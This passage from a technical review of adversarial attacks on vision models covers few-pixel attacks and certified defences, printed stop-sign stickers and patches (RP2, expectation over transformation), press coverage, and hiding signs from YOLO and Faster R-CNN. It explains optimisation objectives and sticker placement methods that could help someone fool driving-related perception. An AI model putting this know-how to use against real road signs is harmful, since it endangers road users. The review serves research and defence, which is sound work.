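Finding the exact pixel that was changed appears to be harder than detecting that an image has been altered. A 2021 detector that chose the single most suspicious pixel was right 9.1% of the time. A companion method, which used differential evolution to collect a set of suspicious pixels, succeeded in 30.1% of cases.

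Arvidsson and colleagues mention no adaptive attacks when describing these repairs and detectors. The high success rates are therefore evidence of how well the defences work against attackers who don't know which one is in use.

### Voting on images with most pixels missing

*Certified robustness* is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit, even one from an adaptive attack, can change the model's answer on a given image. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) obtained such guarantees by hiding most of the image.

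Levine and Feizi's method makes many copies of an image with $d$ pixels, and each copy keeps only $k$ pixels chosen at random. A base classifier, trained on images with missing pixels, labels every copy, and the method outputs the most common label. The base classifier needs to distinguish a missing pixel from a black one, so they store each colour value $s$ together with $1-s$. The two add up to 1 for any real colour, while a missing pixel has zeros in both places.

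Changing one pixel affects only the copies that contain it, which are a fraction $k/d$ of the total. The other copies' votes stay the same. For a CIFAR-10 image with $d = 1{,}024$ and $k = 75$, the fraction is 7.3%. In the worst case, all of the affected copies voted for the correct label and the attacker changes every one of those votes. If the correct label started with more than 57.3% of the votes, it still has more than half and wins.

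For $\rho$ altered pixels, the largest share of votes that can change is

$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

The fraction on the right is the chance that a random copy contains none of the altered pixels. With seven altered pixels and the same $d$ and $k$, $\Delta$ is about 41.4%, so a label needs more than 91.4% of the votes to be guaranteed. With ten, more than half of the copies contain an altered pixel, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. A sticker covering a tenth of the picture would change about 100 pixels, so defending against it requires a different kind of certificate.

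There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so Levine and Feizi use 1,000 random copies to pick the leading label and another 10,000 to estimate its share of the votes. They then apply the rule to a lower limit for the true share, at 95% confidence. If 5,900 of the 10,000 copies are classified as "dog", the lower limit is about 58.2%, which is enough for a one-pixel certificate. With 5,800, it is about 57.2%, which is just too low.

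A certificate therefore has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. More copies reduce this risk. Levine and Feizi repeated the calculation on MNIST and ImageNet with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, and the median certificates did not change. In practice, the vote that decides the label also relies on a sample, and the classifier abstains if the vote is too close.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certificate |
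|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.72% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.25% | 93.02% | 7 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.22% | 93.02% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.00% | 76.15% | 16 pixels |

On CIFAR-10, when each copy keeps 75 pixels, at least half of all test images are classified correctly and have a certificate that no change to up to seven pixels will alter their label. The defence lowers accuracy by almost 15 percentage points and requires about 10,000 runs of the network for each image. Keeping more pixels recovers some of the accuracy, but each altered pixel then appears in more copies, so the certificates cover changes to fewer pixels.

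The defence works better when the base classifier can tell which pixels are missing. An earlier, similar method by Lee and colleagues replaces the dropped pixels with random colours. Its median certificate was four pixels on MNIST and a single colour value of one pixel on ImageNet. Filling the gaps with one fixed grey works nearly as well as Levine and Feizi's special code, probably because the network can still recognise most of the gaps.

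Levine and Feizi also attacked their classifier on 275 MNIST images, using a black-box method that queried the whole voting system. The median attack had to change 31 pixels, compared with nine for an ordinary network. The certificate covers changes to only eight pixels, so it may be cautious, or a better attack may exist. They did not adapt a gradient-based attack to the voting system.

A later paper, *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024), presents Box-NN, a classifier whose certificates don't depend on chance. Box-NN gave better certificates than randomized ablation for most numbers of altered pixels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

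### Checking every set of pixels

Randomized ablation replaces the original classifier with a less accurate one. Exact verification leaves the network unchanged and determines, one image at a time, whether any change to $t$ pixels could alter the label. It therefore measures the network's robustness but doesn't improve it.

A 28 by 28 MNIST image has 784 pixels, so checking all one-pixel changes means checking 784 positions. There are about 15.6 billion ways to choose four pixels and 2.4 trillion ways to choose five.

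A *box verifier* checks all possible colours for a chosen set of pixels at once. It calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper limits on the value of each unit in the network. If these limits guarantee that the correct label still scores highest, the network is robust to every change of those pixels. If they don't, the network may still be robust, because the limits are often wider than the range of values the network can really produce.

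Calzone, published in 2023 by Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, reduces the number of sets it has to check by checking larger ones. If no change to a block of 50 pixels can alter the label, no change to any four pixels in that block can either, and the block contains 230,300 sets of four. The verifier therefore needs a *covering design*, which is a collection of blocks such that every set of $t$ pixels lies inside at least one of them.

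For example, the numbers 1 to 7 form 21 pairs, and seven blocks of three contain them all: 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. An MNIST image has 15.6 billion sets of four pixels, which about 68,000 blocks of 50 pixels could in theory cover. Real coverings need more blocks because some sets fall in more than one block.

Larger blocks require fewer checks, but each check is more likely to fail. Calzone tests random blocks of different sizes to estimate how often they pass and how long they take, then chooses the sizes that should minimise the total time. When a block fails, Calzone covers it with smaller blocks. If a block of only $t$ pixels fails, an exact but slow solver either proves it safe or finds an adversarial example. Calzone usually finished within a few minutes, but the hardest five-pixel cases took a few hours.

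Its successor, CoVerD, comes from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024). It uses coverings with blocks of different sizes and predicts which covering will be fastest before building it.

Both programs allow all the pixels in a block to change at once, which is more than the attacker can do. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) corrects this. In one of its examples, a unit has the value 3.95, and changes to three pixels could lower it by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55. A box verifier subtracts all three amounts and gets a lower limit of −12. If the attacker can change only two pixels, the verifier can subtract just the two largest amounts, which gives −10.6. In the paper's small example network, the higher limit completed a proof that had failed with the box. On CoVerD's hardest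 test cases, the new limits made it between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast, using eight GPUs and a maximum of five hours per image.

The same paper lists Calzone's exact results for one-pixel changes. A small CIFAR-10 network classified 70 of 100 images correctly, and for 61 of those 70, no one-pixel change could alter the label. For the other nine, or 13%, changing a single pixel could alter it. An attack can give only a minimum for this share, because it may miss a pixel that works. The figure is weak evidence about other networks, because this one was small and had been trained against PGD attacks.

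*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, November 2026) presents the newest verifier. It can fix the position of one altered pixel and let the others be anywhere, so the altered pixels no longer all have to lie inside one block. If the proof succeeds for each of the 784 positions, it covers all 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. Where the proof fails, the verifier fixes another pixel, and once it has fixed all five, it passes the case to an exact solver. The verifier can also start from a covering design, and it samples some cases first to estimate which start will be quicker.

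Deng and colleagues counted only images that the network classified correctly and that had no known successful attack. For changes to five pixels, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 such cases within 30 minutes each, compared with 375 for the improved CoVerD and 100 for the original. The average successful run took 75 seconds on simple fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones. Part of FocusBranch's advantage comes from running many checks at once on the GPU, and the older programs had much less time than the five hours their developers had allowed.

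FocusBranch verified almost all cases with three or four altered pixels, but only 57% with six. Nearly all of these tests used small greyscale images. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested only three-pixel changes and verified four of five cases, in about five minutes each. The largest network they tested had 34,688 units, and even three-pixel proofs for MNIST digits took about 13 minutes per image.

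## Stop-sign stickers that survive distance, angle and printing

An attacker who can reach only the road sign can't set pixel values directly. They choose colours for a printed sheet or sticker, and the printer, daylight, camera and car's software all alter those colours before they reach the classifier. Eykholt and colleagues made their stop-sign stickers work by accounting for many of these changes when they computed the design. Their method is easiest to follow in an early version of their paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), by Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, read alongside three other experiments on the same problem from 2016 and 2017.

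### What the perturbation has to survive

The stop signs in the experiment were 30 inches wide. A three-inch sticker covers a tenth of that width, or about three pixels once the software has shrunk the sign to 32 by 32 pixels. From further away, the sign may be only 16 pixels wide in the camera's picture, and the sticker fewer than two. Enlarging the crop to 32 pixels doesn't bring back the lost detail. From 60 degrees to the side, the sticker also appears half as wide.

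Shade and low sun also shift every colour on the sign. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) explains that a printer can reproduce only part of the range of colours that a screen can show. If a perturbation depends on an exact green, the printer may produce a duller one.

The background changes as the car moves, so the perturbation must work against any background. Because a camera may miss very faint changes, the researchers used visible ones instead and tried to make them look harmless, like fading or graffiti.

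### Photographs of printed pictures

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether ordinary adversarial examples still mislead a classifier when its input comes from a camera. They used ImageNet photographs and the Inception v3 network, and did not adapt the perturbations for printing.

They compared three ways of computing a perturbation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. The second method takes many small FGSM steps, and the third takes small steps towards the label the network had scored lowest for the clean picture. No colour value could change by more than a set limit, which ranged from 2 to 16 on the scale of 0 to 255.

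The researchers printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, holding it roughly straight in front of the page. Codes in the corners of each page let a program straighten the photo and cut out each picture at its original size.

The table gives the results for the largest limit, with 102 randomly chosen pictures per method. The middle columns show how often the network gave the correct label. The *destruction rate* is the share of working adversarial examples that stopped working after being printed and photographed.

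| Method | Clean, photographed | Altered, digital file | Altered, photographed | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Steps towards least likely label | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The method that fooled the classifier most often in the digital file was the least effective on paper. It left only 1% of the pictures correctly labelled before printing but 60% afterwards, not far below the 71.1% for clean pictures. FGSM's cruder pattern mostly survived. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the first method's small steps produce finer patterns, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy.

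Altered pictures with a high score for the wrong label did not always survive. In a further test, the researchers kept only pictures whose altered version scored at least 0.8 for a wrong label. The destruction rate rose to 87.5% for the least-likely-label method and fell to 5.1% for FGSM.

They also applied simple digital changes to see which ones stopped the adversarial examples from working. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the examples from the first two methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% to 90% for the methods that take small steps. This suggests that losing fine detail is a bigger obstacle to these attacks than a change in overall light.

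*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six printed pictures and a newer phone, and unprepared attacks did worse than before. Printing destroyed the perturbations computed purely digitally, including those from FGSM. When the researchers instead used the network's predictions on real photographs to compute the perturbation, the network's accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Six pictures are very few, and the equipment was different, so the rate at which unprepared perturbations survive may depend heavily on the printer and camera.

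Neither experiment closely resembles an attack on a real road sign. The researchers printed the whole picture, including the background. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also notes that Kurakin's printouts seem to work only directly in front of the camera, with little variation in light, distance and angle.

### Optimising over random views

An attacker can make a perturbation sturdier by computing it for many views at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this *expectation over transformation*, or EOT. They look for the altered image $x'$ that solves

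$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_t \mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\, d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $t$ is one transformation, such as "rotate by 10 degrees and darken slightly", $T$ is the range of transformations from which the program draws at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all transformations in $T$. The first part is high when the network gives the target label $y_t$ a high score for the transformed image. The second part subtracts a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for visible differences from the original $x$.

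The program can't try every possible transformation, so at each step it draws a random batch, computes the gradient for each view and follows the average gradient. Suppose the gradient for one colour value is +0.6 in a frontal view but −0.5 and −0.4 in two tilted views. An attack on the frontal view alone would raise the colour value, but the average over all three views is −0.1, so EOT lowers the value slightly. Over many steps, this keeps the changes that help in most views.

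Athalye and colleagues first tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, choosing a random wrong label as the target for each. The transformations included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, changes of size, shifts, noise and slight changes in brightness. Over 1,000 random views of each altered photograph, the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. The test views came from the same range of transformations as those used to compute the perturbation, so this figure doesn't measure how well the attack works outside that range.

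The method also works for three-dimensional objects. A graphics program draws the object in a given pose with the attacker's pattern on its surface. Each pixel of the resulting picture is a weighted sum of colours in the pattern plus a fixed amount for the background, so the attacker can use the gradient to adjust the pattern. In tests on ten digital objects with 20 target labels each, the average success rate across random poses was 83.4%, though it varied widely between objects and labels.

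Athalye and colleagues then had two objects made on a colour 3D printer. They had found large colour errors in the prints, so they included random errors in $T$, letting the red, green and blue channels each vary by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3. They also let the brightness range from half to double. They took 100 photos of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Object | Wanted label | Network gave the wanted label | Another wrong label | A correct label |
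|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects in every photo. The experiment is strong evidence that an object can mislead a classifier from many directions, but two objects are too few to estimate how often the attack would work with other objects.

Athalye and colleagues found that the more transformations a perturbation has to withstand, the larger it generally has to be. A car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, so a road-sign attack is likely to need a fairly conspicuous change.

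### A patch for any scene

Averaging can also remove the need to know the scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, published a few months after the first stop-sign paper, computed a single patch $p$ that would work in almost any photograph:

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[\log P\big(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big]$$

The function $A$ takes a photograph $x$, rotates or rescales the patch according to $t$, and pastes it at position $l$. The program chooses $x$, $t$ and $l$ at random, so the patch can't depend on any particular background. The patch completely replaces the pixels underneath, and the formula has no penalty for visibility.

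Brown and colleagues computed one patch to fool five ImageNet networks at once. To imitate an attacker who can't inspect the target, they also computed patches on four networks and tested them on the fifth. They pasted each patch into 400 photographs at random positions and in a range of sizes, and used a picture of a real toaster as a control. Patches computed to produce the label "toaster" did far better than the picture. But the patches had to be much larger than a perturbation made for one image and one known position.

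In a physical demonstration by Brown and colleagues, a network labelled a photo of a table with a banana on it "banana" with a score of 97%. When the researchers put the printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with a score of 99%. The patch worked less well on a phone app from another developer, where it had to take up a large part of the picture. The researchers think this may be partly because they had not optimised the patch's colours for printing.

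The banana demonstration works because an ImageNet classifier must return one label for a scene with several objects. Brown and colleagues expect that a detector would report a toaster without changing its other detections. A patch next to a stop sign might therefore do little harm. To make a sign classifier output "speed limit", the attacker has to put the perturbation on the sign itself.

### Robust Physical Perturbations, term by term

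The stop-sign method is called *Robust Physical Perturbations*, or RP2. In the final version of the paper, published in 2018, Eykholt and colleagues minimise a sum of three terms:

$$\min_\delta\ \lambda\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\Big(f_\theta\big(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)\big),\,y^*\Big)$$

The perturbation is $\delta$, the classifier is $f_\theta$ and the wanted label is $y^*$.

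The mask $M_x$ confines the change to the permitted region. It is an octagon for a poster that covers the whole sign, and for stickers it matches their outline.

In the size penalty, $\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p$ measures how large the change is, and $\lambda$ sets how much that size counts. A higher $\lambda$ gives a fainter change, which is harder to notice but may be less effective.

**The non-printability score.** NPS is high when the perturbation uses colours that a printer can't reproduce. Sharif and colleagues had introduced it in 2016 for patterned glasses frames that mislead face recognition. If $R$ is the set of colours to be printed and $P$ a list of printable ones, then

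$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{c\,\in R}\ \prod_{q\,\in P}|c-q|$$

If a colour is on the printable list, its distance from that entry is zero, so the whole product is zero. For example, if the list contains three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the product for 0.5 is zero. For pure white, 1.0, it is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, and for 0.7 it is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024.

This is an odd way to measure printability, because the penalty depends on a colour's distance from every printable colour, not just the nearest. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* gives a version that uses the squared distance to the nearest one. White then has a penalty of 0.01 and 0.7 has a penalty of 0.04, which reverses their order. Both versions depend on the quality of the list of printable colours. According to *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), attacks of this kind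 have relied on a fixed reference palette instead of measuring the printer in use.

The loss $J$ is low when the network gives a high score to the label the attacker wants. RP2 calculates the **expected loss** by averaging $J$ over a set of pictures, $X^V$, which includes real photographs of the clean sign from different distances and angles and in different light. The early version of the paper used only real photographs, 34 of them for the poster attacks. The final version adds synthetic changes to brightness, cropping and viewpoint. The function $T_i$ fits the perturbation to each picture, so if the sign is tilted in a photograph, the stickers tilt with it.

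EOT simulates its views, whereas RP2 starts from photographs. Athalye and colleagues object that taking and preparing so many photographs is laborious, and that the approach doesn't clearly extend to solid objects. The second objection matters less for a flat sign, and real photographs capture effects of light and lenses that a simulation might leave out. But the photographs are of the sign before the attack, so they don't show how a printed sticker will look on it, and the RP2 researchers solved some of the printing problems by hand.

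### Choosing where the stickers go

Evtimov and colleagues first shaped their stickers as the words "LOVE" and "HATE", above and below the word "STOP", because people are used to such graffiti. These stickers worked less well than the full poster. The researchers suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that had little influence on the label.

To find more influential parts, they first ran the calculation with a mask covering the entire sign and used $L_1$, the sum of the absolute changes, as the size penalty. This concentrated the perturbation in a few small regions. They drew rectangles over these regions, used the rectangles as the new mask, and ran the calculation again with an $L_2$ penalty.

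The $L_1$ and $L_2$ penalties differ when a change is spread out. Changing one colour value by 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.9 under both. Spreading the same total over nine values, at 0.1 each, still gives 0.9 under $L_1$ but only 0.3 under $L_2$. An $L_2$ penalty therefore favours a faint change across the whole sign. Spreading a change doesn't reduce the $L_1$ penalty, so the calculation puts the change where it lowers the loss most and leaves most other values alone. Once the rectangles are fixed, the calculation no longer needs to find a small area and can use $L_2$ to set the colours inside them.

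Evtimov and colleagues attacked two classifiers, and for one of them the stickers were plain black and white rectangles. They explain that changes limited to a small region must be large, and black and white are the largest changes available. This also makes the stickers easy to print.

The printed stickers still needed adjusting. White on ordinary paper looked too dark in the photographs, so the researchers switched to photo paper, which reflects more light. When the software shrank a picture taken from far away or from a sharp angle, the edges of the stickers blended with the red around them, so the researchers made all the stickers larger than calculated. The published success rates are for these hand-adjusted stickers.

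### Two classifiers and fifteen camera positions

The researchers found no public classifier for US road signs, so they trained one on the LISA dataset and called it LISA-CNN. It has three convolutional layers and assigns one of 17 labels to each 32 by 32 pixel image. Its training set had 4,083 images, with no more than 500 of any sign. It classified 91% of the test images correctly.

The other network, GTSRB-CNN, is larger and uses the German dataset. The researchers had no German stop signs to photograph, so they replaced the German stop signs in the dataset with US ones. GTSRB-CNN classified 95.7% of its test images correctly.

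For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions: five angles at 5 feet, three at 10 feet, two each at 15 and 20 feet, and straight ahead at 25, 30 and 40 feet. The largest angle was 60 degrees. A photo counted as a success only if the network gave it the target label and had correctly classified an unaltered sign from the same position.

For the drive-by tests, the researchers mounted a phone on a car and filmed the sign while driving straight towards it at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away. They made two recordings for each test and classified every tenth frame.

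| Altered sign | Network | Wanted label | Stationary photos | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, full poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Stop sign, "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | – |
| Stop sign, black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
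| Right-turn sign, poster with altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | – |

The graffiti-like stickers failed only at close range. They produced the attack's target label in only one of the five photos from 5 feet, but in all seven from 15 feet or more. In the drive-by tests, too, the networks classified the altered stop sign correctly when the car was within about 5 feet of it. The attack failed in about one frame in seven, but Evtimov and colleagues point out that a correct classification at this distance comes too late for a car to react.

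The stickers worked against GTSRB-CNN in every photo taken from straight ahead. All three failures were in photos taken from an angle. In two of those, the network classified the sign as "stop", with scores of 0.75 and 0.90.

### What the success rates leave out

The researchers cropped the signs by hand before classifying them, so that each picture was framed like those used to compute the perturbation. A car's software has to find the sign by itself and will frame it less neatly. When Eykholt and colleagues later used random crops that kept most of the sign in view, targeted success with the abstract stickers fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The networks still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, which is also dangerous if the sign says "stop". (The team went on to adapt RP2 to detectors, which need no cropping, as Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues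 (2017) reported in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*.)

Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. LISA-CNN gave a clean stop sign an average score of 96.8%. With the black and white stickers, the average score for "speed limit 45" was 62.4%, and in two photos from 5 feet it beat "stop" by only 39% to 30% and 37% to 31%. The classifier once labelled the altered right-turn sign "stop" with a score of 13%. If a car ignored every reading with a score below 50%, it would have rejected four of the 15 successful attacks with black and white stickers. In those cases it would still have missed the stop sign, but it wouldn't have read a speed limit in its place.

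The samples are also small. Even if each photo counts as an independent trial, 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate of about 80%. The 33 video frames are even less independent, since they all come from two recordings of the same sign on the same track. The tests didn't systematically vary the weather or lighting, and nothing blocked the camera's view.

Evtimov and colleagues give 45 feet as the minimum stopping distance at 30 mph, but they took all of the stationary photos from 40 feet or less. To stop in time at that speed, a car would have to recognise the sign before reaching any of those positions. Only the drive-by tests cover the distances at which it would have to start braking, and in those tests the car never went faster than 20 mph.

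Both kinds of test used a clean sign as the baseline, so they don't separate the effect of carefully placed stickers from the effect of covering part of a sign with anything. The weaker results for the word-shaped stickers suggest that placement matters, but those stickers also differed in shape and colour.

The attackers had the weights of both networks. Evtimov and colleagues expected that stickers computed on one network could also mislead another, but they didn't test this and called it an open question. Neither network controlled a car. In the drive-by tests, a phone in a moving car filmed the sign while a team member held it up in a mostly empty parking lot, and the researchers classified the frames afterwards. They explicitly left the rest of a self-driving car's control system out of their study.

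### "Hacked" cars in the press

Many news reports described the experiment as an attack on cars. In August, Autoblog (2017) reported that researchers had worked out how to hack self-driving cars with stickers. Two days later, Engadget's *You can confuse self-driving cars by altering street signs* (2017) had a subheading about sending autonomous cars "crashing into each other". SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* correctly gave the paper's success rates for the stop sign, but presented them as the rates at which the researchers had tricked vehicles.

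Car Throttle's *Self-Driving Cars Could Be Fooled Into Dangerous Manoeuvres By Anyone* went furthest, falsely claiming that the researchers had hacked an unnamed manufacturer's driving software and tested the stickers on it. The error may come from misreading the white-box assumption.

Other accounts were more careful. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) described an attack on a classifier, noted how few signs the researchers had used to train it, and said that the classifiers in real cars were probably more robust. But it wrongly described an attacker who can only show the system signs and observe its outputs. That would be a black-box attack, which is much harder than the white-box attack the researchers carried out.

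Morris (2017), in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, reported that the experiment used no commercial driving or vision system. He also quoted the researchers' own Q&A, where they wrote that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars". UC San Diego included a similar caveat in a news item about one of the researchers, a former student, but only after announcing that the team had shown how to trick self-driving cars.

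Supporting the headlines' claims would have required tests on real vehicles. UC Irvine (2025) announced such tests more than seven years later and presented them as the first demonstration that stickers on road signs can confuse self-driving vehicles.

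## From a cropped sign to a whole street scene

In the 2017 stop-sign sticker study, researchers cropped each sign by hand. A car needs a detector to find the sign first, and the sign may be a small patch near the edge of a picture of the whole street. In October 2017, four researchers reported that two ordinary detectors still recognised the stickered signs.

### How a detector finds a sign

The attacks in this section target two families of detector. *One-stage* detectors, such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), find and label objects in a single pass. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, describe how YOLO v2 works. YOLO v2 divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. Each box has 85 numbers. Four give its position and size, one is the *box confidence* (the probability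 that the box contains any object), and 80 are scores for the possible labels.

The program multiplies the box confidence by the highest label score and drops the box if the result is below a threshold. A box with a confidence of 0.6 and a "stop sign" score of 0.7 gets 0.42, above the threshold of 0.1 that Eykholt and colleagues used. Several boxes usually cover the same sign, so a last step, *non-max suppression*, keeps the highest-scoring box and discards those that overlap it heavily.

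This makes a sign hard to hide. If the attacker spoils only the best box, the program keeps the second best. The attacker has to push the score of every box on the sign below the threshold, at every size the sign takes on as the car approaches.

*Two-stage* detectors such as Faster R-CNN use one network to propose regions that may contain an object of any kind, and a second stage to label each region and adjust its edges. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) point out in *ShapeShifter* that many proposals of different sizes and shapes can cover one object, so an attack has to mislead the labelling in all of them.

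A *hiding attack* makes a detector miss a real object, and an *appearing attack* makes it report one that isn't there. The terms come from *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). An attacker can also change only the label on the box the detector draws around an object, which is similar to attacking a classifier.

### The case against worrying

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) raised the first objection in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, published in July 2017, shortly before the stop-sign stickers became public. They used three standard methods to alter 100 cropped photos of stop signs to fool YOLO, then printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. Because the printed signs were small, a distance of 1.5 metres corresponds to several metres from a real sign.

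| Printed picture | YOLO found the sign at 0.5 m | YOLO found the sign at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | 57% | 29% |
| Many small FGSM steps | 29% | 27% |
| Szegedy's optimisation method | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the altered signs about as often as the clean ones. But it missed most of the clean signs too, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent.

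One attack, however, worked better from further away. On 30 signs altered with FGSM to fool a road-sign classifier, YOLO's detection rate was 47% at 0.5 metres and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% for clean prints. Lu and colleagues think this coarser pattern was easier to see from further away. They claimed more generally that a perturbation works only within some range of distances, so a car could still find the sign by taking a running majority vote over its video frames.

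They also drove towards printed signs with a camera on the windshield. YOLO rarely made a mistake, and the one error they describe was a sign labelled "sports ball" in two frames. However, they had computed each perturbation for a single picture, without averaging over views, and they concede that their attack wasted effort changing irrelevant parts of YOLO's output.

In their second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photos and videos from the sticker experiment. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photos, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues show sample frames but give no counts, because they judged the effect too strong to need a significance test.

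Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool than a classifier. A classifier's images are cropped closely around the sign, which removes most of the variation in its size and slant. A detector's boxes fit loosely, so the pattern keeps shifting inside them. The attacked classifiers took images of only 32 by 32 pixels, but each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings. The researchers claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

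This test showed that stickers computed for two small classifiers didn't transfer to detectors, but it didn't show whether stickers designed for a detector would fool one.

### The objectors fool a detector themselves

Two months later, three of the four objectors did so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They found that a tiny change could hide a stop sign from Faster R-CNN in a single picture. To make a pattern that worked from many viewpoints, they took 110 frames from 22 videos taken while approaching stop signs. They computed the pattern from 60 of them by lowering the average of each frame's highest "stop sign" score.

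The patterns hid the sign almost every time when they were pasted digitally into the frames, but the two milder ones had little effect when printed on paper. Faster R-CNN found the signs with those two patterns in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for a clean sign nearby. A third, far more garish pattern was the only one that clearly worked in print, with a detection rate of 37% compared with 74% for the clean sign. The clean sign was smaller than the altered one, which should have made it harder to find, so the comparison may understate the effect.

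When the researchers confined the change to a small region, as a sticker would, the attack succeeded only occasionally, on distant signs in digital tests. They concluded that a detector's box prediction acts as a natural defence.

### Attacks designed for detectors

The sticker researchers replied in 2018 with a version of their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), adapted to YOLO v2. Eykholt and colleagues replaced the classifier's loss with

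$$J_d(x)=\max_{s,\,b}\ P(s,b,\text{stop sign})$$

where $s$ runs over all grid cells, $b$ over the boxes in each cell, and $P$ is the probability of a stop sign in that box. Each step of the calculation lowers whichever box scores highest at that moment. Once it has fallen, another box takes its place, and the process continues until none is above the threshold.

They also placed and rotated the sign at random in each scene, because early versions stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the picture. They replaced the size penalty with one on *total variation*, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. This favours smooth areas of colour over fine speckle, which a distant camera would blur.

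The attack had two versions: a poster covering the sign and a pair of rectangular stickers. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign. The attackers used YOLO v2 to compute both designs, so the Faster R-CNN results measure how well the attack transfers to a different detector.

| | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
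|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Stickers could therefore hide a sign in most frames, at least from the detector they were made for. But each recording began only 30 feet away, less than the 45 feet a car needs to stop at 30 mph. The transfer results may also overstate the attack's success, because the Faster R-CNN program ignores detections scored below 80% by default.

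Eykholt and colleagues also tried an appearing attack. They designed a sticker to first raise the confidence of a box to 0.2, then raise its "stop sign" score. With several copies of the sticker on a wall or cupboard, YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They filmed from within 10 feet and called the results preliminary.

ShapeShifter attacked Faster R-CNN directly. Faster R-CNN discards overlapping proposals in a step that has no usable gradient, so Chen and colleagues ran the first stage, treated the surviving proposals as fixed, and computed the gradient of the average loss over all of them. They repeated this at each step of the optimization, with the sign at random sizes and angles on random backgrounds. They changed only the red part of the sign and left the word "STOP" white so people could still read it.

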